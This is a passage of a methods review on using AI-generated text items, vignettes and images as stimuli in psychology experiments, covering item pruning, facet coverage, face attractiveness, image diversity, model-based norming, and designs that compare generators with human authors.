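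Normalised mutual information can also favour a narrow reading of the construct, because the score is high when the items for one facet resemble each other and differ from those for the other facets. If every item about being organised mentions a calendar, the items will cluster tightly. An item about keeping a recipe in one's head while cooking for eight might broaden the facet but would make it less distinct from the others. AI-GENIE also uses the score to choose between two versions of the embeddings. The redundancy step counteracts this narrowing, but only for items similar enough to exceed the cut-off.

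### Which items survive to reach the experts

*What Reaches Expert Review?* (Brooks, 2026) provides direct evidence that an item pool can become tidier while losing part of its content. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 3 wrote 400 pools of 80 Big Five items, 20 for each of a trait's four facets. Brooks then pruned every pool following AI-GENIE, using five embedding models and two ways of estimating the network.

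The share of pools in which the software found exactly four groups rose from 33% before pruning to 73% afterwards. But with the stricter network method, 119 of 1,596 facets lost all 20 of their items when one embedding model was used, as did 27 of 1,600 with another. These losses could not be detected from the number of groups, because when one facet disappears, another can split in two. Conscientiousness lost facets most often, even though its average survival rate was fairly steady.

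Concern about homogeneous survey items predates language models. Brooks cites a 1991 paper in which Boyle asked whether homogeneous items indicate consistency or just redundancy.

The choice of embedding model also affected which wordings were shortlisted. Brooks used the software to assemble a shortlist for expert review, with two items for each of the 20 facets. Shortlists drawn from the same pool of items with different embedding models had a median of only six of their 40 items in common. Every shortlist covered all 20 facets, so a reviewer who checked only coverage would not have noticed that most of the items had changed.

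The generator writes the items, which affects what experts see, but it also changes how much these later technical choices matter. When Brooks switched between two closely related embedding models, the surviving items overlapped more in Qwen3.5's pools than in Gemma 3's, by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt also mattered. One set of prompts let the model name traits and facets in the items, and another prohibited this and described behaviour instead. For Qwen3.5's anxiety items, the survival rates under two embedding models differed by 46 percentage points with the first set of prompts and by less than one point with the second. Brooks chose this example after seeing the results, so it is probably extreme.

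Brooks does not rank the two generators, and no experts or respondents judged the items, so it is unknown which shortlist was best. Still, researchers would be sensible to prune a pool with at least two embedding models and show experts the items on which the results differ.

### What happens when people answer the items

Few studies collect answers to both an established questionnaire and a model's version of it. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (Angelelli, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Body Awareness Questionnaire, which has 18 items about noticing and predicting bodily reactions. ChatGPT wrote two alternatives. For the first, it was given a detailed prompt and rephrased the original items one by one. For the second, the prompt asked only for an 18-item test of attention to bodily reactions that do not depend on emotion. The researchers randomly assigned 178 people to one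 of the three versions.

| Version | People | Alpha | Second factor: strength | Second factor: cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56 | 0.84 | 2.179 | 2.245 |
| Rephrased by ChatGPT | 57 | 0.78 | 1.945 | 2.233 |
| Written by ChatGPT from a loose prompt | 65 | 0.82 | 2.198 | 2.147 |

The alphas did not differ significantly, but the groups were so small that the test could easily have missed a real difference. The formula above also shows that equal alphas would not mean equal content.

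The order of the items by difficulty, however, differed between the two versions. The researchers estimated each item's difficulty, meaning how much body awareness a person needs before agreeing with it. After ChatGPT rephrased the items, the first went from easiest to eleventh, and the second from fifth easiest to hardest, although the order should have stayed roughly the same if only the wording had changed. The two orders have a rank correlation of about 0.56. Some reshuffling would happen by chance if two groups of under 60 people answered identical items, and the researchers did not test how much. The result is therefore a reason to recheck item difficulties after a model rephrases a questionnaire, especially if scores from the two versions will be compared.

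The apparent second factor is weaker evidence. A factor is a dimension that accounts for why some answers go together, and the loosely prompted version seemed to have two while the others had one. But its second factor passed the cut-off by only 0.05, and the original's missed by 0.07. The cut-off is lower for larger groups, and the original's second factor would also have passed at the value for 65 people. The difference may therefore reflect nine extra respondents more than ChatGPT's writing. In a later check that used people's estimated body awareness, all three versions were essentially one-dimensional.

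Lim and colleagues collected human answers on a wider range of constructs. They had four models write items for the Big Five, ten basic values and 24 character strengths, and used simulated respondents to select the most promising. About 77 people then answered each survey, which contained both generated and established items. The table gives results for the selection method that worked best for each set of constructs.

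| Constructs | Alpha, model's items | Alpha, established items | Average correlation with established score, model's items | Average correlation with established score, established items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Basic values | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Character strengths | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The models' items always had a higher alpha than the established items, and they correlated less with the established score. Both results would be expected if the models' items covered less of each construct. However, the comparison of correlations favours the established items, because each is part of the score it is correlated with. This advantage is large for values and strengths, where the score has only four items, and may account for much of the gap. The higher alphas are harder to dismiss as evidence of narrower items, but clearer items could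 also produce them.

### Items that are too concrete

Lim and colleagues also noticed that models write items about more specific situations than established scales do. One established item for conscientiousness is "I am always prepared", whereas a model wrote "I consistently meet deadlines for my assignments". They did not count how often this happens.

Two people are more likely to understand a concrete item in the same way, and it is easier to answer from memory. But it also assumes something about the respondent's situation. Someone who is retired has no assignments, and someone with a strict manager may meet every deadline without being especially conscientious. Brooks lists a person's living situation and the demands of an administrative job among the things that could distort items about being organised.

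The damage grows when many items assume the same situation. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (Huang, Zhang and Chang, 2026) distinguishes what an item is meant to measure from its incidental content, such as the scenario and phrasing. The sum 2 + 2 stays the same when it becomes a story about a boy whose parents each give him two dollars, but a test full of stories about families and money may tire people or seem repetitive. The paper cites evidence that items with more similar content tend to distinguish less well between people, and that overlapping items can be correlated in ways that the intended construct does not explain.

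Suppose eight items in a personality questionnaire cover different facets but all concern deadlines and meetings. People with demanding office jobs may agree with all eight, while people without such jobs may agree with only a few. The answers would then correlate partly because of employment, which would raise alpha and make the score partly a measure of people's jobs. AI-GENIE might not remove any of these items, because they need not be paraphrases of each other.

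Researchers can fix this by assigning situations in the prompt, as with the crossed briefs for vignettes. They could make separate requests for an item about being organised at home, one about being organised with friends, and one that fits any situation. Some general items are worth including because they have proved useful in established scales and models seem not to write them often.

### Looking for empty facets

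Before generating any items, the researcher should list the facets of the construct, define each one and note what does not belong to it. Like the list of workplaces for the vignettes, this list should come from theory, earlier research and interviews with people like those who will answer the questionnaire, not from a model. Fixing the list in advance prevents the researcher from redefining the construct to fit whatever the model produced.

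Two people should then independently assign each item to a facet without seeing which facet the prompt requested, because a model asked for an item about prudence may not produce one. They should also be able to choose "none" or "more than one". In Brooks's data, three embedding models placed an item about acknowledging another person's greater skill closest to humility, and the other two placed it closest to compassion. If people disagree in the same way, the item should not be the only one for either facet.

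The same two people can record the situation that each item assumes. In this invented example, pruning has reduced 60 conscientiousness items to 16.

| Facet | Work or study | Home | Social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Responsible | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Disciplined | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Prudent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The questionnaire has no items about prudence, and 13 of the 16 items are about work or study. Alpha would not reveal either fault, and the items could still form stable groups. Not every cell needs an item, but every facet needs at least two, because researchers cannot tell from a single item whether an answer reflects the facet or the wording.

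To repair the gap, the researcher has to know why the prudent items are missing, which requires keeping every discarded item with the reason for its removal. If the model wrote 15 and the stability test removed them, experts can review them and restore the best. If most of the 15 were paraphrases of "I think before I act", the researcher needs to ask the model for items about specific kinds of caution, such as caution with money or promises. If the model never wrote a convincing prudent item, a person will have to write some.

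The repaired questionnaire is still a draft. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, classes model-written items as candidates that need expert review and further validation before anyone interprets the scores. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes work done in this order, in which researchers used AI-GENIE to generate a first set of items, then tested and shortened it. Adding new items about prudence may well lower alpha a little, but that is no reason to remove them.

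## Generating images

A survey item about a quarrel with a manager leaves readers to imagine the manager, but a picture of the quarrel has to show someone of a particular age, sex and skin colour, in particular clothes, in a room with particular furniture and light. The generator fills in any of these details the researcher does not specify, so its defaults appear in every picture.

A picture of a manager shows every participant the same man, so it lacks the variety that text gains when each reader imagines the manager differently. A longer prompt specifies more of the picture's details, but no prompt can list everything that a realistic picture contains.

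### A library of emotional pictures

Psychologists who study emotion often show people pictures that reliably frighten, amuse or disgust them. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images* (Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generated pictures work as well as those in established collections. The researchers began with 284 pictures that had produced strong reactions in earlier studies and 78 neutral ones, and had ChatGPT-4o describe them. Midjourney and Freepik turned the descriptions into 310 pictures, and the researchers made another 136 from their own ideas. Many pictures needed repairs, such as redrawing hands or removing a second medal from a winner's neck. The researchers then sorted the pictures into 12 categories, including awe, craving and sadness, and chose 20 for each.

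Later variants brought the library to 847 pictures, which the team tested in six studies with 2,470 people from 58 countries. Participants saw each picture for four seconds and rated their feelings from 1 to 7. In the first study, 589 people each saw 12 pictures from existing databases and 12 generated from descriptions of such pictures. The generated pictures scored 0.06 points higher on the intended emotion, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.28, so any average disadvantage is probably small.

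The average hides differences in opposite directions, however.

| Intended emotion | Database pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 4.53 | 5.08 |
| Awe | 4.59 | 4.97 |
| Nurturant love | 4.39 | 4.70 |
| Sadness | 5.17 | 4.96 |
| Anger | 5.06 | 4.80 |
| Disgust | 5.39 | 5.10 |

With the database pictures, disgust was 0.86 points stronger than amusement, but with the generated pictures the gap was 0.02. A study comparing the two emotions could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on where its pictures came from. The team tested an average of only eight database pictures per emotion, so a few unusual pictures may explain part of the difference. But the pattern resembles the mild bad acts in GPT-4's trait sentences. Here the likely cause, according to Behnke and colleagues, is the generators' content filters, which at first blocked even moderate scenes such as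 street fights. Midjourney and Google's Imagen were strict, while Seedream allowed realistic disgusting images, so the choice of generator can limit the strength of a negative condition.

A second project, *Beyond Traditional Stimuli*, found that ratings of pleasantness and arousal were related in the same way for generated pictures as for those in established databases. Its two studies used 160 and 200 negative and neutral pictures.

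### Changing who appears in the picture

Most of the database pictures (83%) showed European or North American settings. Behnke and colleagues adapted 60 scenes to six broad cultural contexts, which gave 360 pictures, and asked researchers from those cultures to review them. The team then corrected 34% of the first batch and 37.5% of a later one. Reviewers objected that pictures of Africa often emphasised poverty, and that some adaptations forced in traditional clothing or flowers to signal a culture.

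Participants felt the intended emotion 0.09 points more strongly when a picture matched their own region (interval 0.02 to 0.15). That is less than a third of the smallest difference between two pictures that the team estimated participants could feel, about 0.32 points. A better reason to adapt pictures is that a study can include people and places that the old databases mostly leave out, apparently without losing emotional force. Generators can also supply scenes that would be hard to photograph ethically, such as children undergoing medical procedures.

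The team also made male and female versions of some scenes, and versions with children, middle-aged adults and older people. They found no clear differences in emotional effect and call the responses comparable. But the interval for the difference in pleasantness between the male and female versions ran from −0.30 to 0.45, so there could still be a difference that people would notice. A researcher who swaps the people in a picture should still have both versions rated. The 360 pictures show only 60 scenes, so an analysis that treats stimuli as a random factor has to group the versions of each scene.

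Without this kind of direction, the same tools narrow representation. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, collected 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva in 2024 and found that the generators reproduced and amplified stereotypes about sex and race. In five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults, people were more likely to choose a stereotypical image when more of them were available. Telling people about the stereotypes could lead them to correct their choices when they considered a stereotype harmful, but not when they considered it harmless.

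Researchers who generate stimuli usually request several images and keep the one they like best. If three of four images of a nurse show a young woman, the researcher will probably keep one of those. The researcher may see no harm in this, but over 40 pictures such choices determine who appears in the study. It is safer to specify the nurse's age and sex beforehand, then choose at random among the images that fit.

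### Generated faces

Behnke and colleagues noticed that every face in their pictures looked highly attractive, and they struggled to generate any that did not. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) compared the attractiveness of generated and real faces. They took 32 photographs of real faces from the Chicago Face Database and used the website Generated Photos to make a counterpart for each, with a similar age, facial structure, and eye and hair colour. They then cropped out the hair and converted all the images to greyscale. Despite this matching, the 54 participants rated the generated faces 4.58 out of 7 for attractiveness and the photographs 3.55.

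If such faces appear in only one condition, the bias is this gap multiplied by the effect of attractiveness on the response, as with the longer emails.

The participants then saw pairs of faces and picked the one they had seen before. They were right 74.8% of the time when both faces were photographs and 65.5% when both were generated, which suggests that the generated faces were harder to tell apart. In mixed pairs, they were right 79.8% of the time if the face they had seen before was generated, but only 58.2% if it was a photograph. Averaged over all pairs, accuracy was higher for generated faces, and Sulimani and colleagues conclude that people might recognise them better. A simpler explanation is that generated faces may feel more familiar, even to people who have never seen them. The figures for mixed pairs imply that participants picked the generated face about 61% of the time, although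 it was the correct answer in only half of these pairs.

There is evidence that generated faces are unusually average. Psychologists picture faces as points in a space where similar faces lie close together and the average face is at the centre. *Too good to be true* reports that face-recognition networks placed generated faces nearer to the centre than real ones. According to UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), the researchers had screened out images with obvious flaws. Such screening could remove unusual faces along with faulty ones. Psychologists who discard every odd-looking face from their own sets may make those sets more average in the same way.

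It is less clear whether newer generators share this tendency. Sulimani and colleagues cite an experiment in which 223 people rated faces from StyleGAN2, an older generator, as 7.7% more trustworthy than real ones. In other studies, people judged such faces to be real more often than they judged actual photographs to be real. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) used 20 faces from Adobe Firefly. Firefly works by diffusion, a different method that gradually turns random noise into a picture. The study's 172 participants judged 43% of these faces to be real, compared with 74% of the photographs. They also judged that the Firefly faces would stand out slightly more in a crowd than the photographed ones (3.18 against 3.05 out of 5).

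Twenty faces are too few to be conclusive, and participants who have just looked for fakes may rate a face as distinctive because of a small flaw. Still, researchers can't assume that faces from a new generator will be more average or more trustworthy than photographed faces, so they need ratings of the faces they will use.

### Whether newer generators produce a wider range

Generated images also repeat each other in composition and subject. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, report that images from two open models, SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 schnell, varied surprisingly little when sampled repeatedly from one prompt. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that quite different prompts, which the generator apparently did not recognise, kept producing the same image of a lady with a bird's head. Style words changed how such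 images looked but left the motif in place, so adding them may not help much.

Training on human preferences is one likely cause of this homogeneity, as it is for text. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) describes generators that produced nearly identical characters from similar viewpoints after this training. The training rewards each picture separately, so repetition doesn't lower the reward. If one kind of picture earns a slightly higher average reward than the others, the generator maximizes its reward by producing that kind every time.

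The most recent comparison suggests that better image generators can produce less varied images. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *ACVA-Bench*, gave six models 150 abstract Chinese words, such as those for loyalty and freedom, and asked for three images of each. A language model scored how well each image expressed the word. The researchers also measured the distances between images of the same word and between short descriptions of the images' metaphors. The last column of the table gives the number of words for which both distances were below the median for the whole collection.

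| Generator | Images that expressed the word | Average distance between images | Words with low diversity, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 90% | 0.173 | 112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 80% | 0.246 | 49 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 54% | 0.228 | 65 |
| GLM-Image | 49% | 0.274 | 19 |
| Qwen-Image | 13% | 0.297 | 26 |
| NextStep-1.1 | 10% | 0.286 | 37 |

GPT-Image-2 was best at expressing the words, but it kept drawing wedding rings and hearts for marriage and a flying bird for freedom. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 was much more accurate than the original Qwen-Image but less varied. Some of the original's variety must come from failures, because images can fail to express a word in many ways. But Gemini was both more accurate and more varied than Qwen-Image-2.0, so greater accuracy need not reduce variety this much.

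One reason for caution is that the study had no human artists or photographs for comparison, so the last column shows only which generators were narrower than the others. The automatic accuracy scores also agreed only loosely with people's (a correlation of 0.36), and a prompt of one abstract word leaves far more to the generator than a researcher's brief would.

Wang and colleagues also found that, for 31% of the words, NextStep-1.1 changed the style and composition from image to image but kept the same metaphor, so the sets looked more varied than they were. Image embeddings can miss this kind of repetition, just as text embeddings can miss a shared plot.

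### Describing pictures and drawing them again

Behnke and colleagues had one model describe a picture and others draw it from the description. Repeating these two steps shows which images the models tend to produce. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had Stable Diffusion XL draw a picture, LLaVA describe it, and Stable Diffusion XL draw the description, for 100 rounds. They ran this loop 700 times, from 100 varied prompts at seven temperatures. One run began with a prime minister studying a peace deal, passed through a library and ended in a luxurious red room. Other runs ended in gothic cathedrals, cities at night or lighthouses in storms. A lighthouse also featured in half of the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected.

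Hintze and colleagues count 12 final motifs, but cluster counts are as unreliable here as they are for text. They found roughly 15 to 20 groups at each temperature but only 12 when they pooled all the temperatures. The drift itself was consistent, and it recurred when they combined four image generators with four describing models. These were all older open models, so current ones may drift less or settle on other motifs.

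The drift also starts early. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes another loop, in which the similarity between successive images generally exceeded 0.75 from the second round on. This shows that the images settle quickly, but not that different runs end up alike, because a loop that preserved its first picture would also give high similarities.

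One round of describing a picture and generating a new one is much safer than 100, so a researcher who wants several versions of a photograph should return to the original each time rather than use one generated picture as the source for the next. Checking the description by hand also helps. In Hintze and colleagues' comparison, the describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from round to round, and the image generator for only 0.2%. Using three image generators may therefore add little variety if the same language model writes all the prompts.

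### Visual vignettes and sets of objects

Sociologists often use factorial survey experiments, in which a vignette describes a person or situation and the researcher varies several features independently, such as an applicant's age, job and family. *Using AI for Generating Visual Vignettes* (2025), a conference talk, proposed doing the same with generated pictures, which are more engaging than text and cheaper than staged photographs. It also warned that participants may interpret a picture differently depending on context, or rely too much on visual cues. An article on this approach, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Visual Vignettes in Factorial Survey Experiments* (2025), appeared that November.

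Changing one feature without changing others is harder in a picture than in a text. Replacing "aged 30" with "aged 60" leaves the rest of a text unchanged, but a new picture of an older applicant may also have a different expression, a better suit and a more expensive office. The researcher would then be treating age as independent of wealth when the two vary together in the pictures. Editing one region of an existing picture, or giving the generator a reference picture, keeps more of the scene constant. Behnke and colleagues used both methods and repeated the process until the other features matched.

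Objects are easier, because researchers often want them to be uniform. *Development and validation of an AI-generated real-world object stimuli set* presents 200 everyday objects, each in seven colours and drawn as if standing on a flat surface. Size, colour and orientation tend to vary widely in existing photographic sets. Forty-five younger and 45 older adults rated how easy the objects were to name and how realistic and familiar they looked. Most objects scored highly, which makes the set suitable for virtual scenes. High familiarity would be a drawback in a study of how people recognise unusual objects.

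### A procedure for a set of pictures

Suppose the researcher with 40 workplace dilemmas wants a picture for each. Before generating any, the researcher has to decide which attributes to hold constant and which to vary.

| Attribute | Decision | How to set it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera distance, lighting, picture style | Hold constant | The same wording in every prompt |
| Age, sex and ethnicity | Vary | Proportions from employment statistics |
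| Build, skin and teeth | Vary | Specific features, such as thinning hair or a crooked tooth |
| Clothing and background | Vary | Details from photographs of real workplaces |
| The manipulated feature | Change between conditions only | An edit to one region of the same picture |

The researcher should assign the varied attributes at random or in rotation, as with the written briefs, so that the older workers are not all shown in warehouses. Naming specific physical features will probably work better than using the word "unattractive", which may produce a caricature.

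At least two generators should each make pictures for every condition. For each brief, the researcher can request the same number of images from each generator, discard those that don't follow the brief, and pick one of the rest at random. Keeping the discarded images lets the researcher check later whether the selection removed a particular kind of face or place.

People who don't know the hypothesis should then rate each picture for attractiveness, realism and typicality, such as how much the person looks like someone who does that job. They should also see the pictures in groups of about eight and judge separately how varied the ages, faces and backgrounds are. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) collected human judgements in this way and found that scores based on embeddings did considerably worse when two sets differed only subtly.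 One kind of embedding failed on sets where the background changed but the animal stayed the same.

Finally, the same raters should judge 40 photographs of real people at work, mixed in with the generated pictures and cropped to the same size. Newspaper archives and employers are better sources than stock photographs, which often show models in tidy rooms. The researcher should compare the spread of the ratings as well as their averages. If attractiveness ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0 for the photographs and 0.4 for the generated set, the generated faces cover too narrow a range even if the averages are equal. More specific prompts may widen the range, and if they do not, photographs of volunteers can supply the missing faces.

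## Piloting with people, testing for dependence on the generator, and reporting

The pilot ratings recommended so far all come from people. A language model could rate 40 vignettes in minutes for almost nothing, but it may share the generator's faults. For example, if post-training has left a model with few examples of real cruelty, it may write a mild act when asked for a cruel one, then rate that act as very cruel for the same reason. The stimulus would then pass the pilot when it should have been rejected. A rater from another developer helps only if its faults differ from the generator's. Nobody seems to have tested this directly with vignettes, so it is unclear how often it happens.

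### How well model ratings match people's

Psycholinguists call the collection of such ratings norming. In *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, Trott (2024) had GPT-4 rate English words and word pairs on 24 properties. The rank correlations with published human ratings ranged from 0.39 for dominance to 0.86 for similarity. In five of six datasets, GPT-4 matched the average human rating at least as well as individual people typically did.

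A high correlation can still hide a consistent error, however. GPT-4's similarity ratings for pairs of verbs correlated at 0.81 with people's, yet it rated opposites as far more similar than people did. People also tended to give higher arousal ratings to more pleasant words (a correlation of 0.31), whereas GPT-4 tended slightly to give them lower ones (−0.16). A researcher who used GPT-4 to match stimuli on pleasantness and arousal could easily mismatch them for human readers.

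Trott then repeated several statistical analyses with GPT-4's ratings in place of people's. No effect changed direction, but three of eight changed significantly in size in one analysis, and four of five in another. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

Lang, Kretzschmar and Hansen (2025), in *Using LLMs for experimental stimulus pretests in linguistics*, gave a real pilot task to 132 people and three models, asking whether 116 German expressions for people suggested a man, a woman or neither. GPT-4o and the larger of two Llama models produced totals close to people's, while the smaller Llama chose "man" for 111 of the 116. Each expression received 33 human answers, and people were unanimous on only two, the words for "gangster" and "living being". The models gave the same answer all 33 times for most expressions, partly because the researchers set the temperature to zero,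 but the models also seldom rated an association as weak.

A researcher who used such ratings to plan a study would underestimate how much people disagree, and might recruit too few participants. The risk may be greater with moral dilemmas, since Lin cites evidence that models' moral preferences are more extreme and less nuanced than people's. A dilemma that divides people could look one-sided in a pilot that used only models.

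Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, advise researchers to use model ratings only to supplement human ones, and to check them against a human sample first. They consider model ratings of little use if their correlation with human ratings is below about 0.7. They note that most human ratings become reliable once 10 to 15 people have rated each stimulus.

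The guide is mainly for researchers who need ratings of many thousands of words. Using a model instead of people to rate 40 vignettes would save little. If each vignette takes 45 seconds to read and rate, 15 people need half an hour each, which costs about $112 at $15 an hour. A model is more useful for reducing 400 candidates to 80, provided people also rate a random sample of those it rejected.

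Pilot participants should give the ratings already recommended and also judge how strongly each version conveys the manipulated feature. They should not answer the study's main question, because the researcher could then choose the vignettes that give the desired result.

### Running one manipulation with several sources

A pilot can show that people understand the stimuli as intended, but not whether the result depends on who or what wrote them. To test that, the researcher needs stimuli from several models and several human authors, all using the same manipulation. In one workable design, four models and four people each write a matched pair of vignettes for each of ten shared briefs. The researcher randomly assigns each participant to one of the eight sources, and the participant reads one vignette from each pair, five in each condition.

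A mixed model for the response $Y$ of participant $p$ to pair $i$ from source $g$ is

$$Y_{pig} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 M + \beta_3 CM + (u_g + v_g C) + (a_i + b_i C) + (s_p + t_p C) + \varepsilon$$

Here $C$ is ½ in one condition and −½ in the other, and $M$ is ½ for models and −½ for human authors. The average effect of the manipulation is $\beta_1$. The interaction, $\beta_3$, is how much larger the effect is with model-written stimuli than with human-written ones. The three brackets allow the average response and the effect to vary between sources, pairs and participants. The variance of $v_g$ measures how much the effect differs among models or among human authors, and is the between-generator variance in the earlier formula. Because all the sources share the same briefs, the analysis also needs a similar term for the brief.

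Few studies could include enough sources to estimate $\beta_3$ well. The table uses the assumptions and total number of participants from the earlier worked example, with ten pairs from each source. The middle column gives the chance of a significant interaction if the true effect differs by 0.20 standard deviations between stimuli from models and stimuli from people.

| Sources | Chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 | Smallest difference the study could rule out |
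|---|---|---|
| 2 models, 2 people | 10% | 0.53 |
| 4 models, 4 people | 23% | 0.27 |
| 8 models, 8 people | 37% | 0.20 |
| 16 models, 16 people | 50% | 0.17 |

With eight sources, the study would miss a difference of 0.20 about three times in four, so a nonsignificant interaction is weak evidence that the source doesn't matter. It is better to decide before collecting data on the smallest difference that would change the conclusion, and to use it as an equivalence bound. The researcher can then call the sources equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for $\beta_3$ lies inside the bound. The last column shows the tightest bound each design could meet if the two averages came out exactly equal. With eight sources, unlimited participants would lower that bound only from 0.27 to 0.22.

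The researcher should also refit the statistical model eight times, leaving out a different source each time. If seven sources give an effect of 0.10 and one gives 0.90, the average is 0.20, and removing the unusual source halves it. This check would not reveal a bias that all the language models share, so the researcher should also refit once without any of the language models and once without any of the human authors.

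### How close published studies come

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned participants to stimuli written by several models and several human authors, then tested whether the effect of one manipulation depended on the source. We therefore lack direct evidence that changing the generator changes a study's conclusion.

The closest comparison is between dating profiles written by GPT-4 and by a researcher, in *Generating Experimental Text Stimuli for Psychological Research Using ChatGPT*. That study used only one model and one human writer, and it did not test the interaction. In the main experiments, Alzahrani compared the results with those of earlier studies instead of randomising participants between sources.

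Work on generated pictures has mostly compared their quality with that of human-made ones. According to the survey *AI4Research* (2025), generated images matched researcher-designed ones for validity and recognisability in five experiments. In *Can AI Models Be Used to Generate High‐Quality Pictorial Stimuli*, with 995 participants, generated pictures did better than human-made ones on visual appeal and on how accurately they showed objects and emotions. But a more appealing set of pictures can still make an experimental effect larger or smaller.

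*A Simple Method for Improving Generalizability in Behavioral Science* proposes that researchers state the range of stimuli to which a hypothesis applies, use a generative model to produce examples across that range, and check whether the effect holds throughout. This makes the choice of stimuli more transparent, but the variety of the examples still depends on the generator. Repeating the procedure with other models and a few human authors would test whether the effect does too.

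The best evidence that results can depend on who writes the stimuli still comes from 15 teams of human researchers, who got opposite results with their own materials.

### What each result would mean

If the effect is similar across sources and the interval falls within the equivalence bound, the result probably does not depend on features specific to one model's output. It could still depend on something in the shared briefs, such as a rule that every vignette has two characters.

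An effect that appears only with model-written stimuli may come from a confound. In the earlier example, the model's warm emails were 30 words longer than its neutral ones. The researcher could check whether lengthening the human authors' warm emails by the same amount produces the effect. The models may also have followed the instructions more closely than the people did, in which case the human-written stimuli are the faulty ones. The researcher needs a clear interaction between condition and stimulus source before considering either explanation, because an effect can be significant in one set and just short of significance in the other even when the two effects are nearly the same size.

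A change in the size of the effect is probably the most likely result, and the pilot ratings help explain it. Suppose the two versions differ in rated warmth by 2.0 points when people write the emails and 1.4 when models do, and the effects on perceived competence are 0.40 and 0.28. Both come to 0.20 per point of warmth, so the models may simply have written a weaker manipulation. This assumes that the emails affect perceived competence only through warmth. If the ratio differs between sources, something else in the text is probably involved.

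In either case, the paper should report the range of effects as well as the average. If the average is 0.30 and effects vary between generators with a standard deviation of 0.15, about 95% of generators would give effects between roughly 0 and 0.60. A reader who plans to use the manipulation with new stimuli needs that range.

### What participants suspect, and when to tell them

Most participants may not suspect a model. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, people picked the most likely author from a list that included an AI program. About 94% of those who read a model's messages chose some kind of human, almost the same share as among those who read human-written messages. Even so, they rated the author as better informed than readers of the human-written messages did. A model's style can therefore affect responses even when participants don't suspect a model.

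Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text also matter, separately from the text itself. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) separated the effect of the label from that of the text by showing 556 people passages by a human author and GPT-4, with true labels for some readers and swapped labels for others. Its title describes a bias in favour of human authorship, whereas *A moral Turing test* refers to a pro-AI bias in how far people agreed with moral judgements, so the direction of the bias may depend on the material.

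The simplest way to find out what participants suspect is to ask them after their last response. An open question about the study should come first, before any mention of AI can suggest an answer. The second question could ask whether an AI or a human wrote the text, on a seven-point scale, as *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* did. Participants who read human-written stimuli should answer too, because some of them will also suspect a model.

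It is risky to exclude everyone who suspects that a model wrote the emails. If the warm emails arouse more suspicion than the neutral ones, the exclusions will remove different kinds of people from each condition. It is safer to report the result with and without these participants and to use the full sample for the main analysis.

Telling participants about the model beforehand is more open, but the information then becomes part of the stimulus. Giving the same notice in both conditions does not confound them, but it may change the size of the effect, for instance if readers stop caring about a character's misfortune. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) shows how to test for this. Its 505 participants judged news comments with and without logical fallacies, and different groups saw the same comments with different source labels. A researcher could likewise tell a random half of the participants about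 the model and check whether the manipulation affects them differently.

Researchers can reasonably wait until after the study to tell participants that a model wrote a plainly fictional vignette, since few people would refuse to read an invented story for that reason. Presenting a generated text as a real person's plea for help deceives participants, so the researcher needs an ethics committee's approval, must debrief participants fully, and should let them withdraw their data. If participants will talk to a model directly, they should know this before they agree to take part.

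### Choosing a set after seeing the results

Because generating stimuli takes so little effort, a researcher can produce ten sets, test each on new participants and publish the one that works. If the manipulation has no effect in any set and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one significant result is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

Repeating the study with the stimulus set that produced the largest effect may not show whether the effect generalises. Suppose the effect averages zero across all possible sets but varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.15. Even if the researcher could measure each set's effect perfectly, the largest of ten would average about 0.23. That effect is real for those stimuli, so new participants would confirm it. The researcher would need to test new stimuli to discover that it doesn't generalise.

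*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares adjusting prompts until they support an expected result to p-hacking, in which researchers vary their analysis until the result is significant. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which covers models that label data, points out that configuration choices change the data before any analysis begins. Choosing among sets of stimuli also happens before the analysis, so a reader who sees only the final data cannot detect it.

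The cost of recruiting participants limits this kind of selection, but a researcher could screen hundreds of sets for free with simulated participants. Simulated participants' answers are also a poor guide to how people respond. In *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models*, the correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across 66 defensible ways of setting up one simulation.

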